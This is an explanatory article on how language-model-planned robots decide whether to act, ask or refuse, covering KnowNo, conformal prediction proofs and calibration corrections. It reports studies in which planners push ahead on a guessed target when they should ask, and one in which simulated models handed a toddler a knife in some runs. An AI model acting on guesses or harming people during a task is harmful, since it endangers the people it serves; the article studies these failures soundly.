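# How language-instructed robots decide when to ask for help

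## Ambiguous instructions and the choice between acting and asking

A language-instructed robot takes its tasks in ordinary speech or text. People leave out details, so the robot often has to choose between acting on its best guess and interrupting someone to ask. Around 2022, research groups began using large language models, the software behind chatbots, to plan what robots do, and studies of when these robots should ask for help soon followed.

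*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a person who tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person means the plastic bowl but hasn't thought to say so. If the robot picks the metal one, it may damage the microwave or start a fire. If it asks "which bowl?", the person only has to spend a few seconds answering. Asking is clearly right here, but the choice is harder when the robot is fairly sure of the answer, a mistake would do little damage and the person is busy in another room.

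### From an instruction to a step

A robot's planner turns an instruction into a next step. The planner is now usually a large language model, which takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers put the instruction and a description of the surroundings in the model's prompt and treat the text that follows as the robot's next step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used an object-recognition program to list the things visible to a table-top robot as text, and this list served as the description.

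*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gave the language model less freedom. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model scored how likely each description was to be a valid next step, and a second model estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot stood. The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two, then repeated the process until the best-scoring step was "done". In the example of the two bowls, the robot can lift either one, so the success estimates are nearly equal and it picks whichever bowl scores slightly higher overall. The weakness of this method is that the robot has no option to ask which bowl the person meant.

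Newer planners accept images as well as text. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connects a general vision-language model, which takes both, directly to a humanoid's library of walking, picking and drawer-opening skills. In one demonstration a person says "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and the robot uses stored images to find the medicine, which is out of view. People will presumably make requests like that at home. When Google DeepMind (2026) showed its own model controlling a humanoid, the instruction was to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", which leaves much less to guess.

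Planners make mistakes with high confidence because their probabilities reflect which text plausibly comes next, and "put the metal bowl in the microwave" is a plausible sentence. Ahn and colleagues add that a language model has never observed the consequences of what it writes. When asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen doesn't have one.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) measured how often planners hold back when they should. They generated 6,069 instructions that a robot ought to query or decline, based on 1,250 images from robotics datasets, and gave them to six vision-language models. The best model held back on 39.0% of them, and a Google model built for robot planning on 16.5%. When an instruction fitted several objects in view, the rate across the six models was 2.6%. GPT 5.4's most common failure,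 with 964 cases, was picking one plausible target and carrying on.

Some of those guesses were surely harmless, since a person who wants "the wooden block" at the edge of the table may not care which block. Stronger models have come out since the test in May 2026. Still, extra reasoning effort made the GPT 5.4 models hold back less often, so there is little reason to expect longer reasoning alone to solve the problem.

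### Three reasons to ask

A robot may need help because the instruction has several readings, because it cannot tell what it is looking at, or because it understands the request and cannot carry it out. Papers often run these together. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that the field uses its basic words inconsistently, and propose the following definitions:

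- Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge. A robot told to fetch the toy car from under the table, and unable to see the car, doesn't know whether it is there.
- Ambiguity arises when an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as with "pick up the apple on the table" when there are several apples.
- Vagueness belongs to concepts without sharp boundaries. "Clean this table thoroughly" doesn't settle when the job is finished.

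An instruction can be both ambiguous and vague. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about which table is meant and vague about how close to get.

For a robot deciding whether to ask for help, it is more practical to call an instruction ambiguous if it leaves more than one plausible next step and a wrong choice matters. This depends on the surroundings and what the person wants, as well as the words. A request for a soda is not ambiguous in this sense if the person would be happy with either Coke or Sprite. Some vague instructions are ambiguous in this sense. Ren and colleagues tested their method, KnowNo, on "a few blocks", which could mean two or three, and on "next to the green bowl", which could mean any of four sides. Sun and colleagues write that KnowNo overlooks vagueness. That seems fair for "thoroughly", which doesn't give the robot a short list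 of alternatives to choose from, but less so for "a few".

Perception problems call for a different response. Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, score a robot's perception separately from its plan, because a robot can see everything correctly and still plan badly. When the perception score is poor, their robot looks again. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend that the toy car move to get a better view. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the planner handles the unclear command before the partly hidden surroundings, because a different target changes the entire route. Asking a person about a perception problem makes sense mainly when a second look hasn't settled it.

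Perception remains a weak point even for current models. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so the figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, but it suggests caution about tests that give the planner a tidy written list of objects.

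Robots also get requests that they understand but cannot fulfil, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Whether a request is impossible depends on the robot. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine. For a cooking robot, the request clearly means making coffee. A cleaning robot can do nothing useful, and a massage robot would have to ask for details. When a task is impossible, the robot should say so, because a clarifying question would waste the person's time.

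For this reason some recent work adds a third option, refusing the instruction. If the only bowl on the counter were metal, for example, the microwave instruction would have only one reading, but the robot should refuse it. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), the robot executes, clarifies or rejects an instruction. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) has the robot execute clear instructions, ask about ambiguous ones and refuse those that are infeasible or unsafe.

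A robot can't tell from a single low score which of these problems it has. The score may also be low because the task is unfamiliar to the model, which *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) estimates separately from how clear the task description is. KnowNo deals with instructions that have several readings. Ren and colleagues assume that the list of objects is correct and that the robot can carry out whatever step the planner chooses.

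### Planning as a multiple-choice question

To decide whether to ask, the robot needs a number for each candidate step. The obvious candidate is the probability that the language model gives to the whole sentence describing the step, which is a product over its tokens:

p(step) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A sentence's score is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower whatever they mean. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token sentence scores about 0.35 and a twenty-token sentence about 0.12. The model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same action, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it."

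Ren and colleagues get round both problems by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. One of their kitchen scenes shows the procedure.

1. The prompt describes the scene in words: a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi on a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer. It adds the instruction, "Put the Coke in the drawer please", and a few sample lists of options from other scenes.
2. The language model writes four candidate steps that differ in meaning. Here it wrote: pick up the Coke; put the Coke in the top drawer; put the Coke in the bottom drawer; pick up the Pepsi.
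3. A program adds a fifth candidate, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
4. A second prompt shows the list and tells the model to answer with a single letter. The program reads off the probability of each of the five letters as the next token.

Every answer is now one token long, so length no longer matters, and different wordings of the same action no longer compete for probability. The model's training data also includes many multiple-choice questions.

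The fifth option is useful in this example because the kitchen has no bottom drawer. If the person meant the middle one, none of the model's four candidates is right, so the correct answer is "an option not listed here", and the person then supplies the step. The options are shuffled because a model may prefer particular letters. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it favoured D and E over A and B. Shuffling keeps that bias from favouring the same kind of option every time, though the letter can still raise or lower an option's score in any single scene.

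They also tested how much the conversion to multiple choice helps, in a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls. They set the target error rate ε, the share of scenes in which the user accepts failure, to 0.15. The options varied most in length when instructions left the number of objects open. In those scenes the help rate, the share of scenes in which the robot asks, was 100% with whole-sentence probabilities and 79% with letter probabilities. When the options were of similar length, the rates were 32% and 18%. Averaging the sentence probabilities over their tokens to cancel out length did no better, with help rates of 100% and 36% in the two cases. This suggests that the multiple-choice form improves the model's scores for reasons beyond length.

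The number attached to each letter is the planner's confidence score for that step. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if the planner's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the steps it scores at about 0.8 turn out to be right. Bhatt and colleagues point out that raw scores from machine-learning models generally aren't calibrated.

Scores can be misleading, as in one KnowNo trial where the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer" and there were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers. The robot kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so it had no reason to ask. This happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias in the language model towards top drawers.

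Calibration adjusts how scores are used so that stated error rates match observed ones. An engineer can correct the scores, or keep them and choose the cut-off from example scenes in which the right step is known. KnowNo does the second, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the cut-off so that the right step passes it at a chosen rate.

The method needs access to the letter probabilities, which Derner notes current proprietary models often don't provide. His system instead asks the model the same question ten times and counts the votes. Because ten votes make a coarse measure and are often unanimous, he combines them with the model's own graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

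### Earlier ways of triggering a question

The simplest way to get a robot to ask for help is through its prompt, as *AmbiK* (2025) notes in its overview of methods. Engineers show the model a few examples of a robot asking for help and rely on it to do the same at the right times. For comparison with KnowNo, Ren and colleagues built a version in which the model writes the step it would take and then, following examples, adds the word "Certain" or "Uncertain".

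Prompting can greatly change a planner's behaviour. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on holding back to the prompt, the share of instructions on which Google's robot planner held back rose from 18.2% to 90.8% in a 1,000-instruction sample. However, every instruction in their collection calls for holding back, so a planner that never did anything would score 100%, and the test cannot detect over-asking, meaning asking when the instruction is clear.

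Users also can't reliably set the error rate through the wording of the prompt, even if they know they can accept, say, 15 failures in 100 scenes. Telling the model the penalty for errors doesn't fix this. Derner cites one study in which stated penalties barely changed language models' willingness to abstain, and another in which they changed it in the right direction but by far too little.

The other early approach uses a fixed cut-off. Park and colleagues run the language model 15 times on the same command, varying the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects, and measure how widely the answers scatter. Given "pick a block" and blocks of three colours, the model names different blocks on different runs. They set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of the scatter found on clear commands, so about one clear command in five will count as unclear. The cut-off doesn't control how often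 the robot acts without asking and gets it wrong, because they didn't use ambiguous commands to set it.

Another rule, which Ren and colleagues call Simple Set, takes options from the highest score downwards until their total passes 1 − ε. This would control the robot's error rate if the planner's scores were calibrated. Suppose ε is 0.15 and the planner gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3. The plastic bowl alone falls short of 0.85, so the rule keeps both bowls and the robot asks. But if the planner wrongly gives the metal bowl 0.9, the rule keeps only that bowl, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

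Hand-set numbers are still common. Derner compares earlier systems, including one with fixed weights and thresholds and another with a fixed cascade of rules, and objects that someone has to retune such settings by hand whenever mistakes become more or less serious.

### Enough help, and no more

Ren and colleagues want a robot to succeed in at least a share 1 − ε of new scenes, where the user chooses ε, while asking for no more help than that requires. Either aim would be trivial alone, because a robot could reach any success rate by always asking, provided its users answer correctly, or minimize requests for help by never asking.

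Ren and colleagues formalise the second aim as minimising the average number of options the robot gives the person, which is not quite the same as minimising the number of interruptions. A choice between two bowls and a choice among four each interrupt the person once, but the choice among four counts twice as much. They mention reducing the number of interruptions directly as future work.

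## Proof of an error bound for a single decision

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores of unknown quality into a rule for acting or asking, and a short proof gives an upper limit on how often that rule is wrong. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form in 1998. The method works with any model that scores a list of possible answers, so it suits a planner that chooses its next step by answering a multiple-choice question. KnowNo uses the most common variant, split conformal prediction, which keeps the model fixed and sets the cut-off using a separate batch of labelled examples.

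### Setting the cut-off

An engineer who calibrates KnowNo collects N scenes like those the robot will meet and records, for each, which of the five options the person meant. In the scene with two bowls, the label is the step with the plastic bowl. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step scenes. The rest is arithmetic:

1. For each scene, subtract the planner's confidence in the right option from 1. The result, the scene's nonconformity score, is high when the planner gave the right option little weight.
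2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this score q.
3. In a new scene, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Robotics researchers still use this method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model but forms its prediction sets in much the same way, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the rule to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions.

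Suppose an engineer has 19 labelled scenes and the user accepts failure in one scene out of five, so ε = 0.2. Then (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16, and q is the 16th smallest score, which is also the fourth largest. If the planner's confidence in the right option was 0.05, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38 in the four scenes where it was lowest, the scores for those scenes are 0.95, 0.88, 0.69 and 0.62. So q = 0.62, and an option needs a confidence of at least 0.38 to pass. The right option passes in 16 of the calibration scenes and fails in the three with the lowest confidence.

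With that cut-off, the robot can end up in three situations:

| Scene | Highest confidence scores | Options that pass | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple and a dirty sponge: "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" | Apple in compost 0.56, sponge in landfill 0.20 | One | Composts the apple |
| A plastic bowl and a metal bowl: "Place the bowl in the microwave, please" | Plastic bowl 0.44, metal bowl 0.41 | Two | Asks which bowl |
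| Several snacks: "Put that away" | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | None | Asks, with no options to offer |

The scores in the first two rows come from an illustration by Ren and colleagues, whose cut-off of 0.21 would lead to the same two decisions. The third row is hypothetical. The cut-off depends only on the calibration scenes. If it had been 0.43, the robot would have put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking, even though the kitchen was the same.

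An empty set, as in the third row, always counts as a failure, because KnowNo asks for help whenever the set doesn't hold exactly one option, and the person halts the robot if the right step is not in the set. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, suggest two general remedies, which are to fill the empty set with the model's best guess or to lower the cut-offs until something passes. With the best guess, the robot in the third row would act at a confidence of 0.30. Asking an open question such as "What should I put away?" seems safer.

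Empty sets can occur only if the cut-off is above 0.2, because five confidences that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.2. At 0.21 they almost never occur. Above 0.5 no two options can pass together, so the robot either acts on a single option or has an empty set. A confident planner with a high target error rate could have a cut-off that high.

"An option not listed here" can also be the only option that passes. Read literally, KnowNo's rule has the robot execute the option in any one-option set, but this one names no action. The person can supply the missing step only if the robot asks, so an engineer has to treat this set as a request for help. A help rate that counts only sets of two or more options omits these requests and the empty sets.

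### Why the right option passes often enough

The new scene also has a nonconformity score, equal to 1 minus the planner's confidence in the option the person wants. The robot can't compute this score because it doesn't know what the person wants. The prediction set contains the option the person wants exactly when the planner's confidence in it is at least 1 − q, or equivalently, when the new scene's score is at most q.

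Now put the new scene's score together with the N calibration scores. If all N + 1 scenes come from the same source, independently of one another, nothing marks out the new one, and its score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. The new score is at most q when it ranks among the lowest k of the N + 1 scores, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Therefore

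coverage = k / (N + 1) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

With 19 scenes and ε = 0.2, this gives 16/20, or 0.8. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but ties can only raise coverage.

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new scene. With 400 scenes and ε = 0.15, taking 85% of 400 would select the 340th score and give coverage of 340/401, slightly below 0.85. The formula selects the 341st score, which gives 341/401, slightly above 0.85. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) also prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, when no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(N + 1). For 400 scenes that is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the error rate is never far below the rate the user agreed to accept.

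Small calibration sets can't support very strict error targets. If ε is less than 1/(N + 1), the formula requires a score beyond the last one, so the robot must keep every option to guarantee the bound. With 19 calibration scenes and a target error rate below 5%, it would ask for help every time.

The proof does not assume that the planner's confidence is accurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that if the scores are pure noise, the prediction sets are random collections of answers, but still large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate. A robot with poor scores therefore asks more questions. If the planner had given the right option a confidence of 0.02 in four of the 19 scenes, the cut-off would have dropped to 0.02 or lower and nearly every option would have passed.

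When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, above the 85% target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

The proof limits how often a planner that is confident and wrong will act without asking, but it does not rule out this error in any particular scene.

### The calibration set actually collected

The proof averages over the random draw of both the new scene and the calibration scenes. Strictly, the 1 − ε bound therefore applies to someone who collects a fresh calibration set for every new scene. A robot's owner instead calibrates once and uses the same cut-off for months. If the calibration scenes happened to be easy, the cut-off will be too high for that whole period.

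Vovk (2012) derived a guarantee for this case in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Once q is fixed, coverage is the share of all possible scenes whose score is at most q. That share varies from one calibration set to another, and if no two scores tie, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1)ε rounded down.

For 19 scenes and ε = 0.2, the beta distribution of coverage has parameters 16 and 4. Average coverage is 80%, but about 13% of calibration sets give coverage below 70%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that, in general, the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an engineer gets a calibration set with low coverage.

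A larger calibration set narrows the spread in coverage but does not eliminate it. With 400 scenes and ε = 0.15, nearly half of calibration sets give coverage a little under 85%, and one in a hundred gives less than about 81%.

Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating to a stricter working error level than the one the user asked for. They choose a small probability δ, 0.01 in their experiments, and lower the working level until at most a share δ of calibration sets would miss the target:

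Beta quantile at δ, with parameters N + 1 − v and v, ≥ 1 − ε.

Here v is N + 1 times the working error level, rounded down. For N = 400, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.15, the largest v that satisfies the condition is 44, where the quantile is about 0.851. At v = 45, the quantile drops to about 0.848. The working error level is therefore 44/401, or roughly 0.11.

| | Plain calibration | With the correction |
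|---|---|---|
| Working error level | 0.15 | about 0.11 |
| Score that sets the cut-off | 341st smallest | 357th smallest |
| Average coverage | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Coverage that 99 in 100 calibration sets reach | about 81% | about 85% |

If the user accepts 15 failures in 100 scenes, the robot now asks more questions and fails in about 11 on average. The extra questions give 99% confidence that this particular robot meets the target.

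The correction can be smaller when there are more calibration scenes. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which for a 90% target typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. With 19 scenes and ε = 0.2, no correction is strict enough. Even if the engineer uses the largest score as the threshold, the chance that coverage falls below 80% is 0.8 to the power of 19, about 1.4%, which is more than the 1% allowed.

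### From coverage to finished tasks

Ren and colleagues use coverage, a property of sets of options, to bound how often the robot fails at a task such as heating the bowl. If the set contains only the right step, the robot does it. If the set contains the right step among others, the robot asks and the person picks the right one. The robot can therefore fail only if the right step is missing. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, this happens in at most a share ε of scenes, so the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of its tasks.

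The failures in that last case vary widely in seriousness. If the set holds one wrong step, the robot carries it out. If it holds several wrong steps, the person sees that none fits and stops the robot, which takes a little time. The target error rate limits the combined rate of both failures, so it doesn't measure how often the robot's unaided actions are wrong.

The step from coverage to success relies on several assumptions:

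- **Scenes come from the same source.** The robot's new scenes must be random draws from the same mix as the calibration scenes. Ren and colleagues could arrange this in their experiments by generating both from the same templates. For real use they imagine the robot collecting its calibration set in the user's home, with the user stating what they really meant. Moving the robot to another household would break the assumption unless someone calibrates it again.
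- **The scoring procedure stays the same.** The proof needs confidence scores that don't depend on the calibration set. An engineer who rewrites the prompt until it does well on those 400 scenes, and then calibrates on them, will get a cut-off that is too high.
- **The person answers correctly.** Someone who misunderstands the question, or says yes to get rid of the robot, can turn a covered scene into a failure.
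- **The robot can do what it chooses.** A robot that mistakes one bowl for the other, or picks the right one and drops it, has failed at the task, but not in a way that the bound counts.
- **There is only one decision.** In a longer task, each scene depends on what the robot did before, so the scenes are no longer independent draws.

The basic proof also assumes that exactly one option is right. When several are acceptable, such as a Coke or a Sprite, Ren and colleagues score each calibration scene by the acceptable option that the planner rates highest. The success bound still holds, but if both drinks pass the cut-off, the robot asks a question whose answer makes no difference. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses a score that penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot offers the user all the plausible choices instead of guessing at an unstated preference. The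 extra questions are useful if people often have preferences they haven't mentioned, but they are needless interruptions if people mostly don't care which soda they get.

### What "minimal help" means

The claim that KnowNo minimises help is much narrower than the success bound. It means that the prediction set has the fewest options possible on average for the coverage achieved, provided the planner's confidence scores equal the true probabilities.

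The result comes from Sadinle and colleagues. Suppose an engineer knew the true probability of every option in every scene. Adding an option to a set lengthens it by one and raises coverage in proportion to that option's probability. The engineer would therefore reach the target coverage with the fewest options by adding the most probable ones first, across all scenes at once, and stopping when coverage is high enough. This amounts to using a single cut-off for every scene, as KnowNo does.

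Ren and colleagues think that the condition on the scores may hold approximately for language models trained on large amounts of text. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain letters and the model they used in the kitchen was biased towards top drawers. The condition is a little stricter than it has to be, because the scores only need to rank options, across all scenes, in the same order as the true probabilities. If the ranking is wrong, coverage still holds but the sets are larger than necessary.

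The Beta correction also adds some slack. With 400 calibration scenes, KnowNo's sets are at best the smallest that give 89% coverage. Someone who knew the true cut-off for 85% coverage could use smaller sets.

Even with perfect scores, keeping sets small on average doesn't guarantee that the robot asks for help as rarely as possible. Suppose a robot faces two scenes. If its sets contain one and three options, it acts once and asks once. If both sets contain two options, it asks both times. The average set size is two in both cases, but the help rate rises from 50% to 100%.

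The smallest-set rule can actually choose the worse of these. Imagine that a robot meets only two kinds of scene, equally often, and that its scores are the true probabilities:

| | Option probabilities | Single cut-off at 0.20 | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | Keeps both | Keeps the first |
| Scene 2 | 0.40, 0.32, 0.18, 0.10 | Keeps two | Keeps three |
| Coverage | | 86% | 85% |
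| Average set size | | 2 | 2 |
| Help rate | | 100% | 50% |

Both choices meet an 85% target, and no smaller sets would. A single cut-off can't produce the alternative, because it always includes the option at 0.20 before the one at 0.18. The robot therefore asks for help every time, when it could have met the same target by asking half as often.

Vovk and co-authors described the other goal, making sets of more than one option as rare as possible, in a 2005 book. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) turned it into a practical method in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*. Their nonconformity score comes from a penalty that adds a small amount for each option in the set, plus a fixed amount when the set grows from one option to two. Each option after the second adds only the small amount, so sets tend either to stay at one option or to grow well beyond two. In one of their illustrations,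 with ten possible answers, the set jumps straight from one answer to seven.

On image classification and multiple-choice questions, the method often greatly reduced the share of sets with more than one answer, for example by 20%, while average set size rose only slightly. The exchangeability proof works for any score that stays fixed during calibration, so the coverage bound still holds. Wang and colleagues didn't test robots, but a robot using their score would presumably interrupt people less often and ask longer questions when it did. That is probably preferable for someone working in another room.

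### An average over scenes

The success bound is an average over all the scenes a robot meets, so failures can be concentrated in one kind of scene. In their kitchen trials, Ren and colleagues drew instructions in equal shares from seven kinds, one of which was potentially unsafe requests such as "Place the bowl on the stove, please." A robot that got all of these requests wrong and the other six kinds right would succeed in 85.7% of scenes and still meet the 85% bound. Nothing in the trials suggests that this happened.

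KnowNo uses a single cut-off, so its coverage is likely to be somewhat uneven. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this method gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which works like the Simple Set rule but uses calibration scenes to decide where to stop. It handles hard cases better, but its sets are larger on average.

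A user would prefer a guarantee that the set contains the right step with probability 1 − ε in each scene, whatever the kitchen looks like and whatever the person says. Statisticians call this conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman with proving that no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the data.

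To see why, take a scene with exactly these two bowls, this counter and this wording, so rare that 400 calibration scenes almost certainly include nothing identical. Suppose two households differ only in this scene, with the person meaning the plastic bowl in one and the metal bowl in the other. The calibration scenes look the same in both households, so the robot forms its prediction set in the same way. To meet the 85% guarantee for this scene in both households, it has to include each bowl at least 85% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other option, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove the general version. With five options, the average set would contain at least 4.25 of them, so the robot would ask almost every time, even when the instruction was clear.

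The original results apply to inputs that vary continuously, which written scenes do not. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends them to cases where individual inputs can recur, as long as enough of them are rare compared with the size of the calibration set. Descriptions of real kitchens would easily meet that condition. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility with a different argument, so a cleverer proof is unlikely to avoid it.

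The remaining option is a weaker guarantee. If similar scenes have similar right answers, a method can learn from neighbouring examples, and conditional coverage becomes achievable as the calibration set grows. Instructions fit that assumption badly, because changing a single word can change the right step. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) instead limits an average of the error rates that gives high rates more weight, so low rates elsewhere can't as easily mask a very high rate on a small share of cases. Engineers can also measure the problem afterwards. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers ways to estimate how far a method is from conditional coverage, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest the simple check of computing coverage separately for each group of cases and reporting the lowest figure.

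For a household robot, the most practical fix is probably to calibrate separately for each kind of instruction, which Angelopoulos and Bates call group-balanced conformal prediction. The bound then holds within each group, including the unsafe requests, but each group needs its own calibration scenes. Splitting 400 scenes into seven groups leaves about 57 in each. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.15, the Beta correction then lowers the working error level from about 0.11 to about 0.05, so the robot would ask noticeably more often in every group unless someone labelled more scenes. The robot would also have to recognise a request as unsafe before it could apply the right cut-off.

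## Proofs for plans of several steps and for changed conditions

The bound so far covers one decision, but a robot that heats someone's lunch has to decide which bowl to take, whether to cover it, and where to put it afterwards. Suppose the robot's prediction set misses the right option in 15% of decisions. If the misses are independent, all three sets contain the right option only 61% of the time. If no two misses fall in the same plan, all three do so 55% of the time.

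An engineer could keep misses over a three-step plan to at most 15% by aiming for 5% at each step. Ren and colleagues consider this kind of correction too conservative. It also needs more data as plans get longer. A ten-step plan would need a target of 1.5% per step, and with fewer than 66 calibration scenes the robot would have to keep every option at every step.

Even the 5% per step isn't guaranteed, because the steps of a plan are not independent draws from the same distribution. The right lid depends on the bowl, for example, and if the robot has already picked up the wrong bowl, its next decision may be unlike any in the calibration set.

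### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

KnowNo gets round this by treating the whole task as the unit of calibration.

1. An engineer collects N tasks and records the right option at every step, describing each step as it looks when all earlier steps went right. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 such tasks, more than twice as long as for single decisions.
2. The confidence for a whole sequence is the planner's lowest confidence in any of its right steps.
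3. The engineer subtracts this number from 1 to get the task's nonconformity score and finds the cut-off as before, including the Beta correction.
4. In a new task, the robot applies this one cut-off at every step, and acts or asks as before.

Suppose the planner gives the right option confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45 at the three steps of a task. The sequence's confidence is the lowest of these, 0.45, so its nonconformity score is 0.55. With a confidence cut-off of 0.40, the sequence passes. The robot acts alone at the first two steps, because the other options have total confidences of at most 0.1 and 0.3. At the third step it asks for help if another option also passes, for example with 0.42, and acts alone if none does. With a cut-off of 0.50, the right option at the third step fails. Either a wrong option passes and the robot carries it out, or nothing passes and the robot has to ask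 an open question.

The robot can't look at the whole sequence in advance, since it sees the third decision only after making the first two. The lowest score solves this problem, because a minimum is above a cut-off exactly when every number is:

lowest confidence in the sequence ≥ 1 − q, if and only if confidence at step t ≥ 1 − q for every t.

The sets the robot builds one step at a time therefore allow exactly the same sequences as a set built from the complete task. Steps within a task aren't independent, but the tasks are drawn independently, so the proof for a single decision applies to whole sequences.

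The bound still holds when the robot makes mistakes, even though the calibration data contains only steps that follow correct steps. As long as each set contains the right option, the robot either executes it or gets it from the person, so the next decision also follows a correct history. The first time a set misses the right option, the robot may enter unfamiliar conditions, but that task already counts as a failure in the proof.

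Longer plans bring more questions at each step. The cut-off depends on the planner's lowest confidence in a right option anywhere in the plan, which tends to be lower over ten steps than over three, so the cut-off has to fall as plans get longer. If steps were independent and all tasks had the same length, a 15% error target for the whole plan would let 15% of right options fall below the cut-off in one-step tasks, 5.3% in three-step tasks and 1.6% in ten-step tasks. The lower cut-off applies to every decision, including the easy ones. In real tasks it may not have to fall this far, because the low-confidence steps probably cluster in the same hard tasks.

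Ren and colleagues extend the claim about minimal help to plans, again provided that the scores match the true probabilities. This condition is harder to meet for plans. If the confidences in the example were exactly right, the probability of the whole sequence would be their product, about 0.28, but KnowNo uses the lowest confidence, 0.45. Using the lowest confidence can also rank sequences in the wrong order. A sequence with confidences 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.125, and one with 1, 1 and 0.45 has a probability of 0.45. KnowNo scores them 0.5 and 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.48 would keep the first and drop the second, even though the second is more likely.

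As with single decisions, keeping the fewest possibilities doesn't always minimize interruptions. If the three steps of a plan have sets of two, two and one options, there are four possible sequences and the robot interrupts the person twice. If the sets have one, one and five options, there are five possible sequences but the robot interrupts only once.

### When several next steps are acceptable

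A robot told to clear three blocks from a table can take them in any of six orders. The acceptable plans form a tree, and the acceptable options at the second step depend on which block the robot took first.

Ren and colleagues reduce the tree to one branch. In each calibration task, they take the acceptable option with the highest confidence, move to the next decision, and repeat until the task is done. They then calibrate on that branch as if it were the only correct sequence. They prove that, in at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks, the robot's sets contain the acceptable option with the highest confidence at every step along the branch.

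When the robot acts alone, it stays on the branch used in calibration, because a single option that passes must be the one with the highest score. When several options pass, the person decides. If they choose an acceptable option other than the highest-ranked one, the robot moves to a part of the tree that played no role in calibration, and the proof no longer applies. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of confidence and ask the person to pick the highest-ranked acceptable one.

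Someone reading a ranked list on a screen may well take the first option that suits them. A spoken question such as "Should I start with the blue block or the green one?" doesn't indicate that the order matters, so a person who prefers green will say green. With blocks this is probably harmless, since the remaining decisions are about equally easy whichever block goes first. It matters more when the acceptable routes differ in difficulty. If a person would accept soup heated in the microwave or on the stove and picks the stove, the robot may then have to choose among pans and burners, which its planner handles much worse.

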